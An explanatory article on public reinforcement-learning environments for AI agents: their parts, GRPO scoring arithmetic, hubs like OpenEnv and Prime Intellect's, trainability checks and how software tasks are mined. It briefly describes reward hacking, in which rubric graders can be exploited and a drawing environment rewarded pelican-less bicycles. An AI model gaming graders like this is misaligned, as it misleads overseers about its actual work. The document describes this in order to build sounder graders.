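# Public reinforcement learning environments for AI agents, and the domains that lack them

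## What a training environment is and how an agent learns from it

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. The model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actions it took in high-scoring attempts more likely. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for instance by running commands, calling tools or clicking through web pages. It makes its attempts in an environment, which is a simulated or sandboxed setting with a set of actions the agent may take and a state that those actions change.

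Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI. They describe a fast-growing, mostly private trade in environments. Public environments matter because anyone with an environment can download an open-weight model and train it further. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight Qwen3 models on R2E-Gym, a public collection of software tasks.

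### The parts of an environment

Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, lists five parts that all agent environments share. The task is a goal, usually in plain language. The state is whatever the agent can alter, such as the files and processes on a machine or the rows of a database. The actions are what the agent can do, such as run shell commands or call a particular tool. The grader, also called a verifier, inspects the result and returns a score. The harness, which Zhang calls a "scaffold", is the software that passes observations to the model, reads its reply, carries out the action and appends the output to the history. All of this normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that a bad command damages nothing outside it.

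At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ based on all its observations and actions so far. The state then changes from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend on sₜ and aₜ. When the attempt ends, the grader computes a reward r between 0 and 1, typically from the final state. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and its recorded steps are called a trajectory.

A grader should check the state rather than the agent's account of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Some graders are code that runs tests or compares database entries, and others are language models that mark the work against a rubric. Zhang considers rubric grading easier to set up but also easier to exploit by reward hacking, which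 means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

The word "environment" has no settled meaning, so counts of environments may not be comparable. Barber and Denain found that some people use it for a single container with one task, and others for a collection of containers with many tasks. A simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly holds one. "A thousand environments" can therefore mean a thousand tasks or hundreds of thousands. In the documentation for Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub*, a public library, "taskset" means a collection of tasks together with the code that loads and scores them, and "environment" means only the control flow among the agents that work on a task.

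Anthropic points out that a test of an agent evaluates the model and the harness together. Changing the harness can therefore change the pass rate, which is the share of rollouts on a task that the grader counts as successful, even if the model and the task stay the same.

### One bug, from starting state to score

Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that two of Django's username checks used the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so the checks accepted usernames that ended in a newline.

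Grosse was filing an ordinary bug report, but it converts easily into a training task. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the format in *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of tasks built from GitHub issues. The starting state is a container holding Django's code as it stood before the repair. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes recreating this state by resetting the repository to the commit that was current when the issue was filed. The prompt is the text of the report. The agent does not see the tests that will decide its score.

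Suppose the agent begins by searching the code for `UsernameValidator`. The harness runs the search and returns a file name and some line numbers. The agent opens the file and, in both validators, replaces `$` with `\Z`, which in Python matches only at the very end of the text. It runs a short script to confirm that a name ending in a newline is now rejected, then submits. The harness saves the edits as a patch.

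The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the original code and must now pass; here they would give the validators usernames that end in a newline. The pass-to-pass tests passed on the original code and must still pass, which stops an agent from passing the grader by rejecting every username. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that this scoring treats a partial fix the same as a fix that breaks something else, or as no valid patch at all. An agent that repaired only one of Django's two validators would score 0, assuming the tests cover both, and so would an agent that spent the whole attempt reading the wrong directory.

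### How scores change the model

A single score is hard to learn from unless the trainer has some idea of what score to expect. A success teaches the model more on a task it nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict the expected score, and that model is often about as large as the agent. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses less compute. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the group's average score serves as the expected score. The paper applied GRPO to mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each. GRPO and its close variants have since become common in agent training.

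For an agent, the trainer makes G copies of a task's starting state and lets the current model attempt each copy independently. The grader returns rewards r₁ to r_G. Each rollout then receives an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. With pass/fail rewards and k successes, μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. The advantage of a success is then √((G − k)/k), and the advantage of a failure is −√(k/(G − k)).

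If two of eight rollouts of the Django task succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero. Implementations differ slightly. *ThinkPrior* (2026) divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which would give about +1.62 and −0.54.

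The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) more probable if they come from rollouts with positive advantages and less probable if they come from rollouts with negative ones. It trains only on the agent's own output. *SWE-growth* (2026), for example, keeps tool outputs in the context but excludes them from the training objective, and gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. GRPO also limits how much a single batch can change the model by clipping the update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20% in either direction. The updated model makes the next set of attempts.

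Sharing one advantage across a whole rollout is crude. If a successful agent ran ten useless commands before finding the right file, all ten receive +1.73, the same as the command that fixed the bug. The method still works because useless commands also appear in failed rollouts, so over many groups their positive and negative advantages tend to cancel.

Rare successes get the most weight. A single success in eight attempts gets a weight of √7, or about +2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) observes that the weight is just as large when the success was a fluke. Similarly, if a grader wrongly passes one attempt at a hard task, that attempt is reinforced more strongly than any other in the batch.

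### Why some tasks teach nothing

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. If all eight succeed, every reward and the mean are 1. In both cases rᵢ − μ is 0 for every rollout. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula strictly gives 0/0. Implementations treat the advantage as zero, so the trainer has no update to make from the eight full attempts.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with pass/fail rewards, the GRPO update from one group, before clipping and other regularizers, equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favors the successes and the average direction that favors the failures. The multiplier σ, which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for two successes in eight, and 0 for a unanimous group, which they call "silent".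 Versions of the method that skip the division by σ also get no learning signal from a unanimous group, because every reward still equals the group mean.

How often does a task yield a usable group? Let p be the model's pass rate on it and treat the G rollouts as independent. All of them succeed with probability pᴳ, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. These two events cannot happen together, and any other result contains at least one success and one failure. So

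P(mixed group) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time. With 16 rollouts, the chance that all fail is 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.724, and the chance that all succeed is negligible, so the group is mixed, with both successes and failures, about 28% of the time. With 64 rollouts, the chance that all fail drops to 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.274, so the group is mixed about 73% of the time. If the success rate p is exactly 0 or 1, the group is never mixed, however many rollouts are sampled.

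Large groups leave fewer rollouts for other tasks, though. At p = 0.02, putting 64 rollouts into one task yields 0.73 mixed groups on average, while splitting them into groups of 16 over four similar tasks yields 1.1. Large groups therefore make most sense when suitable tasks are scarce, as they are likely to be in domains with few environments.

Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B and calculated that 44% of groups would be silent at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. About 11% of the problems had a measured solve rate of exactly 0 or 1. Agent tasks will have a different spread of difficulty, and each wasted rollout uses more resources when it involves dozens of tool calls.

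This arithmetic is consistent with the pass rates that environment builders ask for. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses a stricter band of 20% to 80% for groups of eight. Within that band, at least four in five groups contain both successes and failures.

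A pass rate depends on both the task and the agent, so the same environment can be too hard for a small model to learn from, useful for a better one and too easy for a third. Zhang therefore distinguishes difficulty from "trainability" and recommends measuring pass rates again as the model improves. A pass rate of zero may mean that the task is too hard for the agent, or that a missing file or a wrong test makes it impossible. Anthropic reports that, in its experience, a broken task is the more likely explanation when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, and it advises keeping a reference solution that passes the grader.

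*DAPO* (2025) discards silent groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that, with a fixed group size, this tends to remove both very hard and very easy tasks, narrowing training to those of middling difficulty. Its method gives harder tasks more rollouts instead. Wu and colleagues had the model compare its own failed attempts and gave the more promising ones a small bonus, never enough to raise a failure's reward above a success's. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-14B solved 34.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a curated version of SWE-bench, compared with 32.1% with pass/fail rewards alone. The gain is modest, given a standard deviation of about one point between evaluation runs, but it suggests that failed rollouts contain useful information that pass/fail scores don't capture.

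### Benchmarks, datasets, trajectories and imitation

A benchmark can have every part of an environment, but its purpose is to measure agents, and it is usually smaller. According to Zhang, a typical agent benchmark has a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, enough to rank models but far too few to train one by reinforcement learning. Training on a benchmark also makes it unreliable as a measure, so Jimenez and colleagues took their training data from 37 code repositories separate from the 12 that supplied the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench.

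That training data was a static dataset of 19,000 pairs, each containing an issue and the change that resolved it. The team did not require the changes to come with tests. A model can learn from such a pair to reproduce the human fix, but without a test, nobody can automatically score a different fix. A set of trajectories records commands and their outputs as well as the final answer, but only for the paths that some agent took. If a new agent opens a different file, the recording won't contain the result.

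Anyone with a working environment can generate trajectories by running a model in it. Building an environment from trajectories requires reconstructing the state, the tools and the grader. Plenty of public data in a domain therefore doesn't show that anyone can run reinforcement learning there.

Datasets and trajectories do support supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded examples. In the advantage formula, fine-tuning gives every recorded action the same positive weight, whereas reinforcement learning gives the model's own actions positive or negative weights depending on the results. Fine-tuning can use a single good trajectory and needs no grader during training, but there are no successful trajectories to copy for tasks that the teacher (the person or model that produced the examples) cannot solve. Reinforcement learning can surpass the teacher, but it needs a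 reliable grader and attempts that differ in outcome.

Developers often use both, with fine-tuning first. *SWE-Master* (2026) followed this order for a software agent. So did *SWE-RM* (2025), which fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen3 model on privately collected trajectories and then ran reinforcement learning on tasks from two public collections, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. If fine-tuning lifts a pass rate from 0.1% to 2%, the mixed-group formula gives a rise in the share of usable groups at G = 16 from under 2% to 28%. Zhang advises ending fine-tuning once the model handles the harness's format reliably and solves some of the tasks, because further imitation narrows the range of approaches it will try.

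## Where public environments are published, and how to tell whether one can be used for training

No single index covers every public environment. Most are in a few hubs or in collections repackaged for a common interface. Others appear only alongside a new model, so a thorough search has to include model developers' technical reports.

### Hubs and shared formats

Prime Intellect, which sells computing power and training tools, opened its Environments Hub on 27 August 2025. Start-ups were then building environments to sell to a handful of large labs, and Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) argued that open-weight models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. Its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 environments and evaluations two months later, and the company's home page now advertises more than 2,500.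 Part of the early growth came from bounties of $100 for simple jobs to more than $5,000 for hard ones. Builders who took a larger bounty to port an established benchmark had to reproduce its known scores for a selection of models.

Builders write Hub environments with verifiers, an open-source library. According to Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, version 1 of the library divides an environment into a taskset, a harness and a runtime, which supplies the sandbox. Users can change the harness or runtime and keep the same tasks. For example, one command runs the software taskset Scale-SWE with OpenAI's Codex as the harness and Prime Intellect's sandboxes as the runtime, and changing one option switches the harness.

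OpenEnv started out as another hub. Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, launched it on 23 October 2025 in Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025). It has since become mainly an interface between environments and training software. The environment runs as a server, and the trainer controls it with three calls:

- `reset()` starts a new attempt.
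- `step()` submits an action and returns an observation, a reward and whether the attempt is over.
- `state()` asks for the environment's current state.

OpenEnv's tutorial uses the word game Wordle. Each step is a five-letter guess, the observation marks which letters are correct, misplaced or absent, and the attempt ends with a correct guess or after six tries. A trainer that can run Wordle can run a calendar environment through the same three calls, although the actions differ.

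Some OpenEnv environments also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing tools to a model. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), written by OpenEnv's maintainers, the trainer manages attempts with reset, step and state, while MCP describes the tools the agent may call, so agents outside training can use the same tools. MCP support varies, and Wordle still has its own action format, so the maintainers advise checking each environment before connecting to it.

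A committee took over OpenEnv's coordination on 8 June 2026. Its first members included Meta-PyTorch, Nvidia, Prime Intellect, Hugging Face and the data company Mercor, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). Microsoft has since joined. On 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source agent projects, announced four additions, including OpenEnv. Hugging Face's documentation, *OpenEnv*, still warns users to expect bugs and changing interfaces.

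The June announcement also narrowed OpenEnv's purpose to standardizing how people publish and connect to environments, leaving the definition of rewards to other libraries. Readers can therefore infer from an OpenEnv label that a trainer can connect to the environment, but not that its reward is sound. Automatic checks of an environment's quality, and of how much it helps a model learn, were still planned in June.

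Harbor, from the makers of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, packages each task as a directory with an instruction, a container definition, tests that score the attempt and usually a reference solution. Prime Intellect uses Harbor packaging for Terminal-Bench 2 and for three versions of SWE-bench. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym is more like verifiers. It is an open-source library for building environments and collecting rollouts, and it includes some ready-made environments. OpenEnv can serve as the underlying layer for environments written for verifiers or Harbor, so the same environment may appear in several places.

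### Two large releases from 2026

In July 2026 Prime Intellect put 23 existing tasksets behind one interface. Together they hold about 365,000 tasks: 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 in the terminal and 137,600 in search. The tasksets had been built with different containers and scoring methods. For instance, SWE-bench applies its tests through a generated script, while R2E-Gym compares results with expected outputs. Prime Intellect kept each taskset's scoring method and standardized loading, sandboxes and the point at which grading files appear. It also validated several of the tasksets and published cleaned versions.

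The release makes it much easier to train one agent on many sources, but only in three domains. The search tasksets are less complete than the others. All but one supply only questions and scoring, so the user's harness must provide the search tool.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, covered more domains with far fewer tasks. It released its open-weight MiMo-V2.6 models in September, as TechNode reported in *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). The October technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes a public suite of about 7,000 tasks. About 3,000 are software engineering tasks with executable tests, and 2,000 are web development tasks with visual grading. Another 1,000 are knowledge work tasks graded by rubric, and 1,000 ask the agent to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, with rule-based checks. Xiaomi also provides about 1,000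 music-generation tasks.

To demonstrate the suite, Xiaomi first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, on data that MiMo models generated. It then trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO, separately for each domain.

| Training domain | Evaluation | Original Qwen3.5-9B | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
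| Code | SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Code | MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| Cyber | MiMo Cyber Bench (mini) | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| General | AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| General | Terminal Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| General | Toolathlon-Verified | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| General | OfficeQA Pro | 9.0 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| General | JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
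| General | MiMo General Bench (mini) | 28.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| Visual | MiMo Visual Coding (mini) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

Only the final stage used the environments, so the difference between the last two columns shows their effect. Every score rose, by between 2.8 and 15.7 points. On an internal music benchmark, the score went from 45.7 to 52.5. In eight of the eleven rows, though, the earlier fine-tuning had added more than the reinforcement learning did, so a team that starts from the original Qwen model instead of Xiaomi's fine-tuned version is unlikely to reach the scores in the final column.

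The four evaluations with MiMo in their names are Xiaomi's own, and their tasks follow the same distributions as the training tasks. Gains on these average about 10 points, compared with about 6 on the seven public benchmarks. For vulnerability reproduction and web development, Xiaomi tested the small model only on its own sets, so it's harder to say how far those gains extend to other tasks. The smallest gains, 2.8 points on AutomationBench and Toolathlon-Verified, come from single evaluation runs and could be partly noise.

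A separate coding experiment suggests that what the model learned carries over to other harnesses. Xiaomi trained the fine-tuned model in four simple harnesses, then tested it in those four and three it had not trained with, including Codex and Claude Code. Scores rose in all seven harnesses on all three coding evaluations, with the average on SWE-bench Verified rising from 62.3 to 65.7.

The suite is small compared with what Xiaomi used to train its full-size models. Each training step for those models used 1,568 tasks, so the 7,000 public tasks would last fewer than five steps without repeats. Xiaomi's coding data also included requests from its own employees and tasks licensed from vendors.

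### Why counts mislead

Prime Intellect's July post has "365,000+ Environments" in its title, but its text describes 365,000 tasks in 23 tasksets. Barber and Denain found that "environment" is commonly used to mean either a single task or a whole taskset, and here the two counts differ by a factor of almost 16,000.

Even a count of tasks is a poor measure of variety. Two of the 23 tasksets, SWE-smith and PaperSearchQA, supply 39% of the July total. SWE-smith consists of bugs injected into working code, and PaperSearchQA contains questions about biomedical papers.

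Evaluations inflate the figures too. Eight of the 23 tasksets are benchmarks, and two others include test sets. Together these account for about 11,000 tasks, only 3% of the total, so evaluations inflate the number of tasksets more than the number of tasks. The Hub's early figure of 400 also included both environments and evaluations, and Prime Intellect described only about 80 of its implementations as reviewed.

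Overlap is harder to spot. BrowseComp-Plus takes its 830 questions from BrowseComp, and the July total includes both. The search taskset WideSeek has three overlapping sets of 20,000 questions each, with 44,632 distinct questions in all. Prime Intellect used that figure rather than the sum of 60,000.

Some listed tasks are unusable. The July total includes 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, but the default version has 6,275 after filtering and validation. Other entries are demonstrations. OpenEnv's Echo example shows tool calls and error handling, and Wordle makes a good tutorial, but neither adds much material for training agents.

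For a domain survey, the useful figures are the number of distinct training tasks that still work and the number of independent tasksets they come from. The second figure matters because ten thousand tasks generated from one template are much less varied than ten thousand drawn from fifty workplaces.

### Checking whether an environment is trainable

The quickest check is whether anyone can download the whole environment. The tasks, the code and any container images must all be available, and they are often stored separately. A paper with sample tasks or a leaderboard that accepts submissions is not enough. Prime Intellect keeps about 135,000 task images in its own registry, next to the sandboxes it sells, so users running a thousand rollouts at once avoid the download limits they would hit on Docker Hub, the usual public source. Anyone who plans to train on other machines should confirm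 that the images will load there.

The next step is to run the environment. Two checks need no model. Submitting the reference solution should pass, and submitting nothing should fail. The verifiers library has a command that runs both checks across a taskset. A larger trial should follow, because some faults appear only under load. OpenEnv maintainer Sergio Paniego found that timeouts and unavailable scorers in a watercolor-painting project were returning a reward of zero, as if the model had painted badly. Paniego changed the code to return no score in those cases and left those attempts out of training, according to the Agentic AI Foundation post.

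To be usable for training, an environment must include its grader and everything the grader depends on. Tests usually run inside the task's own container. Rubrics depend on a judge model, and a different judge may give different rewards for the same work. Xiaomi used a fixed version of its own model to judge general tasks while training its large models. Someone who reuses a rubric with another judge should first compare the two judges' scores on a few dozen attempts.

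Zhang warns that benchmarks of a few hundred tasks are too small. A few thousand well-made tasks can be useful for training a specialized skill, though broad training needs more. Xiaomi got a 15.7-point gain on its own cyber test from about 1,000 tasks. Prime Intellect and NVIDIA built 2,500 business tasks and used them to train a Nemotron model, whose score on the public part of AutomationBench-AA rose from 34.0% to 57.7% in about 11 hours.

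The tasks must also be suitably difficult for the model being trained. Small changes in wording can alter difficulty a great deal. In Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment from the company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar identifier and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. A published pass rate for another model is only a rough guide. It's better to run the intended model several times on each of a random sample of tasks and count how many tasks produce both successes and failures. If none of 50 sampled tasks does, the share of such tasks in the environment is probably below 6%, because at 6% a sample of 50 would include none only about one time in 22. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe repeating this kind of check throughout the training of the 106-billion-parameter model of the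 same name. They sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools by solve rate and discarded those that the model always or never solved.

Evaluation tasks need to stay out of the training set. Some publishers provide separate training and test sets. For example, PaperSearchQA has 54,907 training questions and 5,000 test questions. In other cases, the user has to check for overlap between tasksets. BrowseComp-Plus shares questions with BrowseComp, so training on it would spoil BrowseComp as a test. Two software tasksets can also share a repository even if they have no tasks in common.

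An environment's code, task data and underlying material, such as a repository or a set of documents, may each have different licence terms. Prime Intellect's cleaned versions keep the licences of the original datasets, so the July release has no single licence. Permission to download and evaluate does not always include permission to train, and a dataset with no stated licence gives no clear permission for either.

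The last thing to look for is a demonstrated gain. A rising training reward is weak evidence on its own. In OpenEnv's Pelican SVG environment, where the model writes code to draw a pelican on a bicycle, automatic checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model had not learned to draw the bird. Better evidence is that a known starting model improves on separate tasks after training on that environment alone. Xiaomi's domain-by-domain runs come close to this. INTELLECT-3 shows that Hub environments can support a large training run, but its strong results can't be traced to any one environment because Senghaas and colleagues trained it on mathematics, code, science, logic, research and software tasks after a round of fine-tuning.

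An environment without a published gain may still be good, since it may not have been trained on yet. A small trial run may be a faster way to find out than searching for papers. Failing any of the other checks is more serious, though some failures are easy to fix.

### Two tasksets compared

The July release includes Scale-SWE, a collection of Python repair tasks, and OpenSeeker, a collection of web-research questions. Each has more than 10,000 tasks, and they look alike in a list of tasksets.

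| Check | Scale-SWE | OpenSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Available to download | Yes | Yes |
| Runs as supplied | Yes, in a container for each task | No, the user must add a search tool |
| Grader included | Yes, executable tests | Partly: it has a judge prompt, but a model must apply it |
| Enough tasks at useful difficulty | 17,202 after validation; a training run shows a workable average | 11,677; difficulty needs measuring |
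| Separate evaluation | SWE-bench Verified is available; check for shared repositories | BrowseComp is available; check for shared questions |
| Licence | Original terms apply | Original terms apply |
| Demonstrated gain | Yes, in one published run | None in Prime Intellect's post |

Scale-SWE passes if its licence suits the user's purpose. Prime Intellect used it to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for two days on six nodes of H200 GPUs. Over about 1,000 steps, the average training reward ranged from roughly 0.17 to 0.50 and finished at 0.42. The pass rate on evaluation tasks ranged from about 40% to 55% and finished at 52%.

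One run by a company that sells training services is enough to show that the tasks work at scale, though it is not strong evidence. The average reward is encouraging for a model of similar ability, but it does not show how many tasks were always or never solved. A much weaker model might be unable to solve most of them.

OpenSeeker passes only in part. It has questions and a way to score answers, but the actions and the state come from whatever search tool the user attaches. A live search engine's results change over time, so two teams training on the same questions months apart are not using the same environment. A page that gives away the answer may also appear after a question is written.

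BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem by supplying its own search tool and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Someone could do the same for OpenSeeker, but collecting documents that contain the evidence for its 11,677 questions would take a lot of work. Until then, it is fair to count OpenSeeker as public training material for web research, but not as a complete public environment.

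## Software engineering and terminal environments

Public training environments are most common in software engineering and in terminal work, where an agent types commands to do jobs such as repairing a web server or converting a folder of files. Most software tasks follow the SWE-bench format, as does the Django repair described earlier.

### From a merged pull request to a task

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which the maintainers merge if they accept it. A pull request that fixes a bug often includes both the fix and new tests that show it works, which are most of what a task needs. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) automated converting these pull requests into tasks for 20 programming languages. The first five steps below are from that paper, and the last two happen whenever an agent attempts a task.

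1. Choose the change. The pull request must resolve a reported issue, add or edit tests, and come from a repository with a permissive licence. Python, Java and Go repositories also need at least 25 stars (users' bookmarks) and 15 closed issues. Rarer languages need 10 stars and one closed issue.
2. Split the change in two. Edits to test files become the test patch, and everything else becomes the solution patch. The code as it stood before the change is the starting state.
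3. Build a container. An AI agent tries to install the project, reads the errors and tries again until the tests run. The resulting script serves every task from that repository.
4. Run the full test suite twice, first with only the test patch and then with the solution patch as well. At least one test must fail the first time and pass the second. The results must also stay the same over three repeats.
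5. Check the issue text. Three language models judge whether it is clear enough to work from, and all three must agree.
6. Hide the tests and the fix. Git, the version-control program, can keep later versions of the code inside the repository, so the builder has to delete that history too.
7. Score the attempt by restoring the tests and running them on the agent's code.

In a made-up example, a user of a Python library that converts durations into seconds reports that `parse("1h30m")` returns 3600 instead of 5400. A pull request fixes the bug in `durations.py` and adds tests to `test_durations.py`. With the new tests included, 117 of 120 tests pass on the old code and 119 pass after the fix. The two tests whose result changed are the fail-to-pass tests, and the 117 that passed both times are the pass-to-pass tests. The remaining test needs a network connection and fails both times, so the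 grader ignores it.

The agent receives the old code and the user's report, and it scores 1 if all 119 tests pass. Its repair of the parser may differ from the original developer's. If the developer's fix introduced a helper function, `split_units`, and one of the new tests calls it directly, an agent with a correct repair would still score 0, because that function isn't in the user's report. Badertdinov and colleagues found cases like this, and they supply each task with the names and signatures of the functions its tests use.

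Very few pull requests survive the whole process:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| From a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Run, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
| Clear issue text | 33,049 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 |

That is about one in 920. The largest loss after the initial filters comes from getting old code to run, where 93% of the remaining candidates drop out. The setup agent had one attempt per repository and succeeded on about a fifth of them. In a separate trial on 103 repositories, the best version succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten, so a bigger budget would probably yield many more tasks from the same pull requests. The setup agent's model calls cost only about $1,900, but building the containers took about 26,400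 hours of machine time, and the finished containers occupy 26 TiB.

### Mining real issues

Public training tasks of this kind began with SWE-Gym. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, with expert-validated tests. The release also included 64,689 Python issues without working environments, which shows that raw material was already much easier to find than runnable code.

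SWE-rebench V2 has 13 times as many tasks, from 3,617 repositories. Python and Go each account for about a fifth. Its advantages are real bug reports and a wide range of languages, and its main weakness is noise. Badertdinov and colleagues labelled tasks that had problems such as unstated function names. Given three attempts, the model GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the unlabelled tasks and 6% of the labelled ones. Some containers are also broken, so the default version in Prime Intellect's July release leaves out whole languages. Badertdinov and colleagues showed that the tasks run, but they did not train a model on the collection to measure how much it would learn.

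They also published more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests with no linked issue. These tasks are useful as a reserve but less reliable. A language model wrote the problem descriptions, and the tasks come with installation instructions instead of finished containers. In a check of 509 tasks made the same way, 23% of the descriptions revealed some detail of the implementation and 2.4% revealed the solution.

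Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, used models for even more of the work. Their Scale-SWE pipeline uses one agent to build the container, a second to write tests and a third to describe the problem. Because the second agent can write missing tests, poorly tested projects can supply tasks too. To limit the number of containers, the pipeline builds them for at most ten pull requests per repository and tries each remaining pull request in the nearest existing container. It produced 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests in 5,200 Python repositories. Four senior PhD students checked a random sample of 100 tasks and judged 94 valid.

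The 100,000 figure comes from the paper, but Prime Intellect gives an upstream count of 20,181 and kept 17,202 after validation, so the smaller figures are better for planning a training run. Scale-SWE covers only Python, and its reliance on models creates a risk. If the test-writing agent misunderstands a change, the third agent will write a description that matches the mistaken tests, and the task will look consistent but specify the wrong behavior.

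### Working back from commits and breaking healthy code

Requiring a linked issue removes nine in ten of the pull requests that have tests. *R2E-Gym* (2025) avoids this requirement by starting from commits, the saved changes in a project's history, and having a model write the issues. Its curated subset has 4,578 tasks from 10 Python repositories. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, R2E-Gym includes only bug fixes that touch at most five non-test files and 100 lines. Small changes are easier to reproduce, and 4,522 of the tasks passed Prime Intellect's validation. However, the tasks cover a narrow range of projects and include no large pieces of work.

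Injecting bugs into working code is cheaper still. *SWE-smith* (2025) starts with a project whose tests pass and alters the code until at least one test fails. The original code is the reference solution, and the failing tests are the grader. The first version had 50,000 tasks from 128 Python repositories and cost $1,360 to make: $1,000 for the bugs, $160 for installation and $200 for issue descriptions for 10,000 of the tasks. Tasks from the same repository share a container, so the collection takes 295 GB instead of the estimated 50 to 150 TB that a separate container for each task would need. SWE-smith has since grown to 88,130 tasks in eight languages, and Prime Intellect's release includes 83,519 of them.

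Injected bugs, however, differ from the ones developers make. When Zhao and colleagues had a model sort tasks by type of bug, SWE-smith's were heavily weighted toward simple logic errors, with fewer of the mismatched interfaces and inconsistent internal states that are common in large projects. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to narrow the difference by having a model learn from historical fixes in reverse, going from working code to the kind of broken code that developers had to repair. Bugs from its two versions were rated more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of cases, a modest advantage.

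An experiment by Zhao and colleagues doesn't establish that real data works better than synthetic data for training, though they conclude that it does. They fine-tuned the same model on successful attempts at tasks from three collections and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 54.8% with SWE-Gym, 54.6% with SWE-smith and 64.0% with Scale-SWE. SWE-Gym and Scale-SWE both use real tasks, but SWE-Gym did no better than SWE-smith, whose tasks are synthetic. Variety and volume could explain Scale-SWE's entire lead, because it drew on far more repositories and supplied more examples. It produced 71,498 trajectories, while SWE-Gym could have produced at most about 12,000 with five attempts per task.

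### Generating terminal tasks

Terminal tasks have no equivalent of the pull request, so builders usually have a model write them. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, did this in four stages:

1. A model receives a random category, difficulty and scenario, such as an engineer searching server logs. It writes a request and a private description of the correct result.
2. It writes a container definition and tests of the starting state, with up to three rounds of repair.
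3. It writes tests of the finished state, which must fail before any work has been done.
4. OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times. The task survives if at least one attempt succeeds.

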